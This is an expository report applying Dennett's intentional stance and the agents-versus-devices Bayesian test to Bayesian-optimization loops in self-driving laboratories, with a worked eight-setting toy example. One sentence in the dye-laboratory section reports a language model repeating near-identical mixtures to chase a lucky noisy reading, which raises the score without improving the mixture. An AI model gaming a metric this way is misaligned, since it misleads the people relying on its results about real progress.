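# Formal tests of agency applied to Bayesian-optimization experiment loops

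## How a Bayesian-optimization experiment loop works

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best setting, such as a reaction mixture or a furnace temperature, when each trial is expensive. In an experiment loop, a computer uses a statistical model of how the outcome depends on the setting to choose the next experiment, the experiment is run, the result is recorded, and the computer updates the model before choosing again. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, traces the method to statistical work on finding the maximum of a noisy process by successive trials. Its most visible use today is in self-driving laboratories, where machines carry out the experiments as well as choosing them. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, call it the most widely used algorithm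 for identifying the next experiment, and according to *Data-driven optimization* (2026) such laboratories rely on it almost exclusively.

An experiment loop looks purposeful. It moves away from settings that give poor results and closes in on better ones, sometimes for days without a person making the choices. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) call Bayesian optimization "primarily goal-directed". In a companion paper, *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026), the same group calls it "goal-seeking" and refers to whatever does the choosing as an agent. But in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimization and a language model for the same job in the same laboratory, and called only the language model "agentic". Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal tests that might settle such disagreements.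 The loop suits these tests unusually well because its model, formula and data can all be inspected. One literature search found no published study that applies them to such a loop, so the verdicts on the loop are new calculations from the tests' definitions, mostly on a small invented example. Results taken from papers are credited to their authors by name.

### The response surface and the surrogate model

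Let x stand for an experimental setting, such as a temperature or a list of volumes. The response surface f(x) is the true relation between settings and outcomes, and the loop can get information about it only by running experiments. The setting the loop chooses next is the query, and the number the instrument reports is the reading, y. The usual assumption is that the reading equals the true outcome plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero. The instrument may also measure something slightly different from what the chemist cares about, which adds an error that repeating the experiment does not remove.

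The loop uses the measurements so far to build a surrogate model, a statistical estimate of the response surface together with its uncertainty. The surrogate is commonly a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outcomes at any finite set of settings are jointly normal. Before any data arrive, the modeller specifies the process by choosing a mean for each setting (often zero) and a kernel k(x, x′), which determines how strongly the outcomes at two settings vary together. Kernels normally make outcomes at neighbouring settings highly correlated and outcomes at distant settings nearly independent, so one experiment can provide information about untried settings.

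Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior. Suppose the loop has run n experiments. Write **y** for the list of readings, K for the n-by-n table of kernel values among the settings already run, k(x) for the list of kernel values between those settings and a candidate x, s² for the noise variance and I for the identity matrix. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at x are

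μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, and the weights depend on how the candidate correlates with each past setting and how those settings correlate with one another. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks as experiments accumulate near the candidate. The readings **y** do not appear in the variance formula, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, the loop's uncertainty depends on where it has measured and not on the results. Laboratories usually re-estimate the kernel's parameters as data come in, so the readings then affect the uncertainty indirectly.

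The common form of the model treats an experiment as one step with one final measurement. Torresi and Friederich extended it so that the loop can also use intermediate measurements. *Data-driven optimization* describes the method as sensible for smooth surfaces with few dimensions, but lists tight budgets and dozens of process parameters among the conditions under which it works poorly.

### Acquisition rules

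An acquisition rule is a formula that uses the surrogate model to score each possible query, and the loop runs the query with the highest score. Every such rule has to balance exploitation (trying settings the model already rates highly) against exploration (trying settings the model is unsure about).

The upper confidence bound makes the trade in the plainest way:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Here κ is a number of zero or more that the user picks. A candidate can score well because of a high predicted outcome, a large uncertainty, or a combination of the two. When κ = 0, uncertainty doesn't affect the score, and as κ grows, the loop runs more of its experiments on unfamiliar settings.

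Expected improvement starts from the best reading so far, m, and asks how much a candidate would exceed it on average, counting any shortfall as zero. For a noise-free Gaussian process this average has a closed form:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − m) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − m) / σ(x)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. Where σ(x) is zero, expected improvement is the larger of μ(x) − m and zero. The formula has no tuning parameter because it already weights the chance of an improvement by its size. Expected improvement is the best possible rule when exactly one experiment is left.

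The surrogate model and the acquisition rule together form a decision rule, a function from the available information to the next query. In theory the function is deterministic, so the same record of past experiments always yields the same query. In practice, software that searches a continuous space for the highest score usually starts from random points, so two runs on identical data can produce slightly different queries.

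Some loops use the same machinery to learn about an unknown quantity instead of to find a maximum. In Bayesian experimental design, the rule scores a candidate by the information its result should yield about that quantity, so a result that reveals a poor setting is worth as much as an equally informative one that reveals a good setting. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li and colleagues combine the two aims in a rule that multiplies the expected information by a weight they call curiosity, then subtracts the expected shortfall of the outcome. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, they prove guarantees for this rule if the weight is large enough, and warn that below this level the loop may keep repeating queries that look good now but yield no new information.

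### Stopping

Neither formula above specifies when to stop. The simplest remedy is a fixed budget of experiments, after which the chemist takes the best result. Another is to stop once the highest expected improvement is too small to justify another experiment. Li and colleagues, in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, suggest monitoring the probability the model still assigns to wrong hypotheses, and their theorem gives a rate at which it declines.

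A loop can also stop exploring while it keeps running. A settled loop repeats one setting because that setting keeps scoring highest in the comparison. In a frozen loop, the surrogate model no longer takes in new results, for instance because someone has switched off the update step. Both loops may send the robot back to the same mixture all day, so they may look identical. Only the settled loop can change its setting in response to a surprising result.

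### Two laboratories

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020, *Nature*) describes an early large demonstration at the University of Liverpool. A wheeled, one-armed robot searched for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. Over eight days it performed 688 experiments in a space of ten variables, with a Bayesian search choosing the experiments in batches. The search kept components that helped, dropped those that did harm, and found mixtures six times as active as the starting formulations. The team also remade the best mixture by hand and tested it under a solar simulator. It yielded 5,448 micromoles of hydrogen per gram of catalyst per hour, against 968 for a control mixture. That ratio of 5.6 is close to the 6.3 from the robot's search.

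The supplement to that paper shows how much measurements varied between nominally identical samples. Every batch of sixteen samples included two controls made to one fixed recipe. Their hydrogen production averaged 670 micromoles per gram per hour, with a standard deviation of 61, or about nine percent. Burger and colleagues also fitted a regression model to the campaign data and ran the same optimizer on it a hundred times from random starting points. These simulated searches needed an average of 161 experiments to reach 95 percent of the maximum. The real chemistry may be rougher than the simulated surface, which was estimated from the robot's own data with artificial noise added. Simulated surfaces are still useful because measuring how close a search has come to the maximum requires knowing the maximum.

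The 2026 laboratory of Qin and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is smaller, and they document its optimizer in full. A robot mixes red, yellow and blue food dye with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres, and a plate reader measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The task is to match three target absorbances. The Bayesian optimizer, which involves no language model, uses a separate Gaussian process for each wavelength. It tries to maximize the negative of the mean squared distance from the target. It begins with 12 random mixtures, then chooses 36 more one at a time by the logarithm of expected improvement, which ranks candidates in the same order as expected improvement but works better with very small values. The budget is fixed at 48 mixtures, or about four hours. Choosing a mixture took the optimizer 16 seconds on average,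 and the physical work took about four and a half minutes.

The optimizer matched the first target, within the instrument's stated accuracy, at mixture 21 and the second at mixture 34, but it never matched the third. In the third campaign, the later mixtures were almost uniformly red, and the error levelled off at roughly five times that of the first campaign. Qin and colleagues interpret this as the optimizer settling into a narrow region of the space. A loop can therefore appear to have found a solution when it has only stopped exploring other regions. The language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, matched all three targets, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. The comparison is suggestive at most, because each method had only one campaign per target. Two of the five authors also co-founded the company that makes the robot and work there.

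The dye experiment also shows that a reading can differ systematically from the outcome, because absorbances at three wavelengths do not determine a colour. For the second target, the two methods ended on mixtures that looked different but had similar absorbances at those wavelengths, so at least one method had matched the absorbances without matching the colour. Noise can also make the reading differ from the outcome. After calculations led the language model to attribute the remaining error to noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading, which improves the score but leaves the mixture unchanged.

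### The eight-setting example

Campaigns of 48 mixtures or 688 experiments are too long to follow by hand, so this report applies each test of agency to a toy loop, the eight-setting example, which no laboratory has run. Its settings lie in a row, numbered 1 to 8, and their true outcomes are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so setting 6 is best. The surrogate model is a Gaussian process with prior mean 0 and variance 1 at every setting. The correlation between two settings is 0.5 raised to the power of the distance between them, which gives 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for settings two apart. Every reading equals the true outcome, with no noise. The loop starts at setting 1, then uses the upper confidence bound with κ = 1, choosing the setting where the mean plus one standard deviation is highest. It may repeat a setting, and if two settings tie it takes the lower-numbered one.

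This choice of correlation makes the arithmetic short. Because 0.5 to the power a + b is the product of 0.5 to the power a and 0.5 to the power b, a measured setting screens off everything beyond it, and the posterior at any setting depends only on the nearest measured setting on each side. Let r = 0.5 and take a setting that lies a steps to the right of one measured neighbour and b steps to the left of another. The general formula then reduces to a pair of equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives

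weight on the left-hand reading = r^a (1 − r^(2b)) / (1 − r^(2a+2b))

weight on the right-hand reading = r^b (1 − r^(2a)) / (1 − r^(2a+2b))

variance = (1 − r^(2a)) (1 − r^(2b)) / (1 − r^(2a+2b))

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the left-hand and right-hand readings. If a setting has a measured neighbour on only one side, d steps away, that reading has weight r^d and the posterior variance is 1 − r^(2d).

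The loop measures −1 at setting 1. This lowers the predicted outcomes at nearby settings more than at distant ones, and the distant ones also remain more uncertain, so setting 8 scores highest and becomes the second query. The outcome there is 0. Of the settings in between, setting 6 is five steps from setting 1 and two from setting 8, so the two measurements get weights of 0.029 and 0.250. Its mean is 0.029 × (−1) + 0.250 × 0 = −0.029, its variance is 0.937 and its standard deviation is 0.968. Adding the mean and the standard deviation gives a score of 0.939.

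| Setting | True outcome | Score for the second query | Score for the third query | Score for the fourth query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 1.336 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 1.815 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.968 | **0.939** | **2** |
| 7 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.854 | 1.575 |
| 8 | 0 | **0.992** | 0 | 0 |

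Setting 6 has the highest score for the third query, by a hundredth. The model is less sure about settings 4 and 5, in the middle of the gap, where the standard deviation is 0.990. But they are closer to the bad reading at setting 1, which lowers their means by more than the extra uncertainty adds to their scores. The reading at setting 6 is 2. For the fourth query, setting 6 has no uncertainty left and scores exactly 2. The next-highest score is 1.815 at setting 5, which has a mean of 0.950 and a standard deviation of 0.865. The loop therefore queries setting 6 again. Because there is no noise, the repeat reading adds no information and the scores stay the same. The loop queries settings 1, 8 and 6, and then stays at 6, the true maximum, having tried three of the eight settings.

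If the surface is reversed from left to right, so that the outcomes are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and nothing else changes, the loop again starts at setting 1 and reads 0. It then goes to setting 8, which is the farthest away and so the most uncertain, and reads −1. With the low reading now on the right, the third-query scores mirror those in the table, and the highest, 0.939, belongs to setting 3. The loop queries setting 3 and stays there. It again ends at the true maximum, which has moved, and the readings were its only information about the move.

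Small changes to the example can also make the loop fail. In the original run, the loop never measured settings 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, so their true outcomes could not affect its behavior. If setting 5 had an outcome of 3 instead of 1, the loop would make the same queries and settle at the second-best setting. The choice of κ also matters. With κ = 0, the loop goes from 1 to 8 and stays there, because the reading of 0 at setting 8 is higher than every other predicted mean. It never tries setting 6, which would have given 2. With κ = 2, it queries 1, 8, 5, 6, 7 and 4 before settling at 6, so it reaches the same setting as the original run after twice as many different experiments.

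Expected improvement gives the same first three queries, with setting 6 scoring slightly higher than setting 5 on the third (0.372 against 0.365). After that, the rules choose differently. Under expected improvement, a setting already measured without noise scores zero because measuring it again can't improve the result, so the loop moves on to setting 5, which scores 0.047, and would go on to visit all eight settings. Every score would then be zero, and the tie rule would keep sending the loop back to setting 1, the worst of the eight, until someone stopped it. Whether a Bayesian-optimization loop settles on a good setting can therefore depend as much on the stopping rule as on the formula that guides the search.

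### The parts that might count as the system

Testing whether "the loop" is an agent requires specifying what it consists of. Some verdicts depend on the system boundary, which is the choice of which parts count as the system and which as its surroundings. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* lists the usual equipment of a highly automated laboratory as an optimizer, automated synthesis or processing, automated characterization, data processing, and a database or orchestration layer. A coarser division is enough for the tests of agency.

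The acquisition rule, which consists of a formula and the code that finds its highest value, is the smallest candidate for an agent in the loop. In Burger and colleagues' laboratory, the optimizer was a software module that chose the mixtures, and a separate process management system sent commands to the robot and the eight experimental stations.

The data record lists the settings tried and the readings obtained. If the prior and the kernel stay fixed, the record is the only part of the decision rule that changes during a run, because anyone could then recompute the surrogate model from it.

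The robot makes a physical sample from each query, and the instrument measures it. This equipment also limits what the loop can find out. For example, the dye laboratory measured at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres because those were the filters in its plate reader.

The chemist decides what counts as a good outcome, which variables the loop may change and how long it runs. Torresi and Friederich describe self-driving laboratories as working "toward human-directed goals". Qin and colleagues wrote custom code for the Bayesian optimizer and set its parameters by hand. People often work during the run as well. In Liverpool, an operator restocked vials and racks, received a text message when supplies ran low, and could clear many faults remotely after checking the cameras. Pilon, Peters and colleagues (2026) built RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost chemistry platform that can run as a fully closed loop or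 with a person in the loop.

The eight-setting example has a counterpart for each of the four parts. The acquisition rule is the mean plus one standard deviation. The data record contains three different settings and their readings by the time the loop settles. A table of the true outcome for each setting replaces the robot and instrument. The chemist's role belongs to whoever chose the prior, the starting point and the rule that a higher number is better.

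## Dennett's intentional stance: does assuming a goal help predict the loop?

One way to decide whether an experiment loop pursues a goal is to see whether assuming a goal helps predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed this standard for people, animals and machines in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His examples are chess computers and thermostats, and applying the standard to the loop is new.

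### The three stances

Dennett calls a strategy for predicting a thing's behavior a stance. An observer taking the physical stance relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of nature. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer taking the design stance assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts the action that would best serve those wants. "Intentional" here describes the way a belief is about something, not whether an act is deliberate. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, gloss this property as "aboutness".

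A decade after the first paper, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior reliably and in quantity, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, no further fact about its internal workings could show that it only seems to have beliefs.

The main example in the 1971 paper is a chess computer. Dennett thought the best machines of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program. An opponent does better to ask which move is most rational, given the goal of checkmate, the rules and the machine's information about the position. This seldom singles out one move, but it narrows the field. Dennett estimates in *True Believers* that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. The method also assumes that the machine plays well. As flaws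 show up, the observer lowers his estimate of its rationality, and if there are enough of them he returns to the design stance.

The thermostat is a much simpler case. An observer can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants". An engineer who understands the mechanism can do without these words, and Dennett calls them a handy crutch for everyone else. He also points out that the thermostat's beliefs are hardly specific to room temperature, since the same device with a different sensor and switch could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The eight-setting loop is similar. It receives one number at a time, and its settings could be temperatures, volumes of dye or anything else that can be put in order. An observer could say that it wants high readings, but could hardly say that it wants hydrogen.

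### Where the loop goes and where it ends

Taking the physical stance toward the eight-setting loop would mean following the electrical state of the computer that runs it. In principle this could predict every query, but it would take an absurd amount of work. The physical stance is more useful when something breaks, because a drained battery can stop a laboratory robot regardless of its program or goal.

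An observer who takes the design stance needs the scoring rule and each reading as it arrives. From these he correctly predicts that the loop will choose setting 8 for the second query and setting 6 for every query after that. He can also predict behavior that the goal would not suggest. If the reading at setting 1 had been 1.74, the loop would have repeated setting 1 forever, because the best untried setting, its neighbour, would have scored only 1.736 (half the reading plus 0.866).

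The simplest way to apply the intentional stance is to assume that the loop wants only the highest outcome. An observer who knows the true outcomes then expects the loop to choose setting 6 from the second query onward. The loop does end at 6, but its second query is setting 8, where the outcome is 0.

The observer wrongly assumed that the loop knew what he knew. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and after one experiment the loop has only a reading of −1 at setting 1. An agent that knew only this and assumed that nearby settings behave alike would next try a setting far from 1, so 7 and 8 both look likely. After the reading at 8, an agent that cared only about the next outcome would stay there, as the loop does with κ = 0. The loop with κ = 1 leaves, so the observer has to assume that it also wants to learn. He would then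 expect it to try the untested gap between 1 and 8, probably in the half nearer 8.

This still doesn't single out setting 6. The loop's scores for settings 5 and 6 differ by a hundredth, and a loop with κ = 2, which the observer would describe as a little more curious, queries 5 instead. The fourth query is a worse problem because the loop repeats 6, whereas an agent that wished to learn would try something new, since repeating a noise-free experiment yields no information. The observer could correct each error by stating exactly how strong the wish to learn is and how alike neighbouring settings are, but he would then be writing down the loop's design, which is κ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5.

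The goal is much more useful for predicting the endpoint. The table lists the loop's queries from each possible starting setting, up to the setting it keeps repeating. The last column shows the queries when only setting 5's outcome is changed, to 3, which makes it the best setting.

| Starting setting | Queries with the original outcomes | Queries if setting 5 has an outcome of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 8, 6 | 1, 8, 6 |
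| 2 | 2, 8, 6 | 2, 8, 6 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 1, 5, 6 | 3, 8, 1, 5 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 4, 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7, 6 | 7, 6 |
| 8 | 8, 1, 6 | 8, 1, 6 |

With the original outcomes, the loop takes eight different paths but always settles at setting 6. When the surface is reversed from left to right, all eight runs settle at setting 3, which is then the best. Dennett illustrates this kind of prediction with a story. A woman answers the telephone and asks the caller, who is coming home early with his boss, to pick up some wine. Without knowing the route, a listener predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle makes the same prediction, but only by working through every turn and touch of the brakes.

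Assuming a goal predicts the loop's endpoint less reliably than the car's. When setting 5 is the best, only three of the eight runs settle there, and the other five stop at setting 6. In the run that starts from setting 1, the surrogate model predicts 0.95 at setting 5, so an observer could say that the loop has a false belief. But the observer would have to compute the surrogate model to discover that belief, and could then predict the next query without attributing any belief to the loop.

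### The stone that wants to reach the ground

Describing a thing as having a goal isn't enough to make it an agent; otherwise a falling stone would be one, because it "wants" to reach the ground. Dennett raises this objection to his own view using a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that everyone already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the description adds no predictive power. The stone's supposed desire adds none either, and unlike the law of falling bodies, it doesn't give the time of landing.

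A goal ascribed to the loop can be just as empty. Someone who watches the loop repeat setting 6 and concludes that it wanted setting 6 has only redescribed the record. "It wants the highest outcome" lets the observer predict where the loop will end on surfaces they haven't seen it search, though some of those predictions are false. It gives the right endpoint in 19 of 24 runs, one from every starting setting on each of three surfaces: the original, the reversed one and one where setting 5 is best. The plain rule "it ends at setting 6" is right in 13 runs, and the program in all 24. The goal's lead over the plain rule depends on which surfaces are in the sample. On the surface where setting 5 is best, the plain rule is right five times and the goal three.

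In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett instead requires that talk of goals unify episodes that a mechanical description would leave unconnected, as when an animal seeks food in many ways in response to many different signals. A thermostat fails this test because one mechanism already connects everything it does, and the eight-setting loop fails because one formula covers every query. The goal adds some unity only across loops with different formulas. Of the four rules tried on the original surface in the previous section, κ = 1, κ = 2 and expected improvement find setting 6, but κ = 0 doesn't.

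### Ten variables and millions of mixtures

In the Liverpool laboratory, each mixture had ten variables. Even five possible amounts of each would give 9,765,625 candidates. After 688 experiments, a standard Gaussian process predicts the outcome of each candidate by a weighted sum of 688 readings, so computing the predicted means alone would take about 6.7 billion multiplications. Nobody could do this by hand. An observer with a copy of the program can run it on a computer, but he is still taking the design stance.

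Predicting the end of a campaign is harder, because running the program requires readings that don't exist yet. Burger and colleagues could simulate their search only because they already had the campaign's data. Without that data, an observer who assumes that the search aims for hydrogen can predict before the first experiment that it will drop harmful components and end on mixtures that produce much more hydrogen than the starting ones, as it did. The prediction doesn't specify a mixture, and the observer would need to know some chemistry to guess which components the search would drop.

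Assuming a goal can also lead to a wrong prediction. The prediction that the dye laboratory's optimizer would match its target within the budget would have been right in two campaigns out of three. Qin and colleagues attribute the third campaign's failure to a search stuck in a narrow region. This explanation belongs to the design stance, which Dennett expects observers to return to when a system turns out to be imperfectly rational.

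### When anyone can read the code

Dennett argues that the intentional stance captures something objective even when behavior can be predicted without it, so being able to print out a loop's source code does not by itself rule the stance out. In an example he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, Martians with unlimited powers of calculation might predict everything people do from physics alone, with no mention of belief or desire. Dennett argues that they would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of what the broker wants groups them together. The eight paths to setting 6 are a smaller example of the same thing.

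Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives an example in which all the rules are known. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are on, and nothing else governs the grid. In principle, someone could build a computer out of moving patterns on the grid and have it play chess against itself. An observer could predict the next move by tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. He could also ask what a good player would do and usually work out a likely answer in his head, so assuming a goal saves him work even though he knows all the rules.

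Readable code doesn't invalidate the intentional stance, but it can make it unnecessary. The eight-setting loop's program is short enough to work through on paper, so an observer can predict the loop's path as well as its endpoint and loses little by ignoring the goal. In the Liverpool laboratory, an observer would lose more by ignoring it, unless they had a copy of the program and only wanted to predict the next query.

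Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use explainability as a criterion of agency, alongside intentionality and rationality. Their models contain explicit probabilities for the state of the world, which they interpret as beliefs, and explicit preferences over observations, which they interpret as desires. Their rule for choosing actions also favours reducing uncertainty. An observer can trace an action back through these parts. The loop's program has similar parts in its surrogate model, its preference for higher numbers and its bonus for uncertainty. But renaming the surrogate model "beliefs" would not change the loop's queries. By Dennett's standard, the new name matters only if it helps someone predict those queries with less work.

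### How much gain, and over what?

Dennett requires the goal to help with prediction, but he gives no threshold for how much help is enough. *Real Patterns* comes closest to a measure. It counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if that description leaves some errors to correct. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the same series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling either wrong. Predicting the loop from its goal is like Jones's approach, and running the program is like Brown's.

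For the eight-setting loop, the size of the gain depends on what the observer counts. If he counts correct predictions and predicts setting 6 for every query from the second onward, he is right once in the first two predictions and 98 times in the first 99, although the loop only repeats itself after the third query. If he counts description length instead, naming one of eight settings takes three bits. On a single run, "it ends at the best setting" therefore saves at most three bits over "it ends at setting 6", and only for a reader who already knows the outcomes. It saves three bits again on each new surface where it is right, but needs extra bits for a correction where it is wrong.

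Whether assuming a goal helps depends just as much on which rival method of prediction it is compared with. Assuming a goal predicts the queries much better than random guessing, but never more accurately than the program itself. A rule such as "it repeats whichever setting has given the best reading so far" falls between the two. It gets the second and third queries wrong and every later one right, without mentioning a goal. Dennett leaves the observer to choose among such rivals. Later proposals use a formula instead, either comparing an agent description with a device description using Bayes' rule or scoring how well a goal predicts the queries.

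## Agents versus devices: comparing two descriptions by Bayes' rule

Dennett leaves the observer to judge whether attributing a goal to a system helps enough with prediction. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) replaces that judgment with a calculation that compares two descriptions of the system. A device description gives an output for each input and mentions no goal. An agent description names a goal and predicts the output that would serve it best. The observer calculates how probable the observed behavior is under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

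The method applies to any system that takes inputs and returns outputs in discrete steps. In an experiment loop, the readings are the inputs and the queries are the outputs. Orseau and colleagues tried it only on an object moving around a small grid, so the figures for the loop come from a new application of their equations.

### A mixture of devices and a mixture of agents

The observer doesn't know in advance which device he might be looking at. He therefore considers a whole set of them, gives each device d a prior weight w(d), and takes a weighted average, which Orseau and colleagues call a mixture:

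M(device) = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, d)

The weights add up to one. If some device in the set predicts the outputs well and started with a reasonable weight, the mixture also predicts them well.

The agent mixture takes more work because a goal doesn't directly specify an output. Orseau and colleagues build it by inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and searches for the behavior that earns the most. The inverse problem starts from the behavior and infers the rewards. The observer lists candidate goals, each one a utility function u that gives every possible history of inputs and outputs a value between 0 and 1. For each goal, he works out which action at each step would lead to the most utility, counting later utility at a discount. This calculation needs a model of the agent's surroundings, which may be imperfect and may improve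 as the agent learns. The observer then averages over the goals:

M(agent) = Σ w(u) × P(outputs | inputs, u)

He gives the two mixtures a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving

P(agent | behavior) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

With equal priors, if the agent mixture makes the behavior nine times as probable as the device mixture does, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9. Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

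### An agent that errs at an unknown rate

A single mistake would rule out the hypothesis that a system is a perfectly rational agent, so Orseau and colleagues allow for errors. Their agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them.

Suppose that the system takes a best action in h of T steps. For a fixed ε, the chance of that pattern of successes and errors is (1 − ε)^h × ε^(T−h). Averaging this over ε gives 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, h)], where C(T, h) is the number of ways of choosing h items from T. The full equation is

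P(outputs | inputs, u) = B × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, h)]

B accounts for the choice among equally good or equally bad actions. If there are A actions in total and b of them are best at a given step, that step multiplies B by 1/b when the action taken is one of the best and by 1/(A − b) otherwise.

The factor 1/b stops vague goals from scoring well. A goal that all eight settings in the example satisfied equally would give each query a probability of 1/8, the same as random guessing.

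### Balloons and walls

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues simulated a grid with walls and four balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the experimenter can dictate its route. The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture consists of tables that give the next move from the last move and the cell directly ahead. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of cell, so each table has 24 entries. This gives about 10^14 possible tables without random errors.

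The observer doesn't have to list them. For each situation, he starts by treating every set of probabilities for the four moves as equally likely. If the triangle has been in that situation N times and made a certain move n times, the probability of that move next time is (n + 1)/(N + 4).

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the route under each description, so the better description has the lower value. A difference of 1 means the route is about 2.7 times as probable under the better description.

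| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
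| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

A simple rule about turning predicts the wall-following triangle's route much better than any of the four goals, although Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls". The triangle that took a long detour still counts as an agent because the blue balloon was hard to reach. For the triangle that changed its target, they added a small chance of switching goals at each step. Without that addition, the agent description would have scored 92.14, worse than the device description.

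The method has no third category for behavior that neither description explains, such as the random walk. Assigning probability 1/4 to each of the walk's 100 moves would give a total log loss of 138.63 nats, lower than that of either description. The device's probability of 0.92 therefore means only that the device description fit the moves less badly than the agent description did.

### Five queries

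The rules of the eight-setting example fix the first query at setting 1, so the test begins with the second. Queries 2 to 6 are at settings 8, 6, 6, 6 and 6.

The device description is a table that gives the next query from the last one. Adding the last reading to the table would change nothing, because without noise each setting always gives the same reading. With eight settings, the probability of each query is (n + 1)/(N + 8), where N is the number of earlier transitions from the last setting and n is the number of those that went to the same next setting. The loop goes from 1 to 8 and then from 8 to 6, each with probability 1/8. It then stays at 6 three times, with probabilities 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. The product of these five probabilities is 1/7680.

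The first agent to consider is an informed one, which already knows the response surface, as the agents on the grid knew where the balloons were. It wants the highest outcome, so its only best action is setting 6. The loop chose 6 four times out of five, and its one error could have been any of seven wrong settings. The equation gives 1/7 × 1/(6 × 5) = 1/210. The probability that the loop is an agent is then 7680/(7680 + 210), or 0.97.

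After each of the five queries, the probability is 0.36, 0.60, 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. Most of the rise comes from the repeats of setting 6. If the settled loop continued until query 11, the probability would be 0.998. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, would probably interpret the repeats differently. They compare how likely a behavior is among policies that do well for some randomly drawn reward with how likely it is among all policies. In their simulated decision problems, staying in the same state was the most predictive feature, and the policies they rated as more goal-directed did it less. This finding may not apply here, because they didn't test an experiment loop, and a loop searching for a maximum should stay at the best setting.

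The informed agent's high probability also depends on a well-chosen goal. On the grid, the observer had to divide the weight among four balloons as possible goals. If he considers eight goals for the loop, one for reaching each setting, and gives each a weight of 1/8, the probability of "agent" falls from 0.97 to 0.82.

Under the informed agent's description, as under the simplest form of the intentional stance, the move to setting 8 is a mistake. A learning agent that follows the loop's own acquisition rule is a better candidate. The definition allows this because a utility function can assign any value between 0 and 1 to a history. If the utility is the upper confidence bound of the latest query, rescaled to that range, and the agent ignores all later utility, its best action is always the loop's next query. All five queries then count as correct, so the likelihood is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6 and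 the probability of "agent" is 0.999.

An observer can infer the agent's rule from its behavior instead of being given the right rule in advance. Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) did this in *Inverse Bayesian Optimization* for 28 people who searched a computer screen for an invisible target. They gave candidate acquisition rules equal prior probability and used Bayes' rule to find which ones best explained each person's second move. Their method assumes that people are optimizing something, but combining it with the agents-and-devices test can address both whether a system is optimizing and what it is optimizing.

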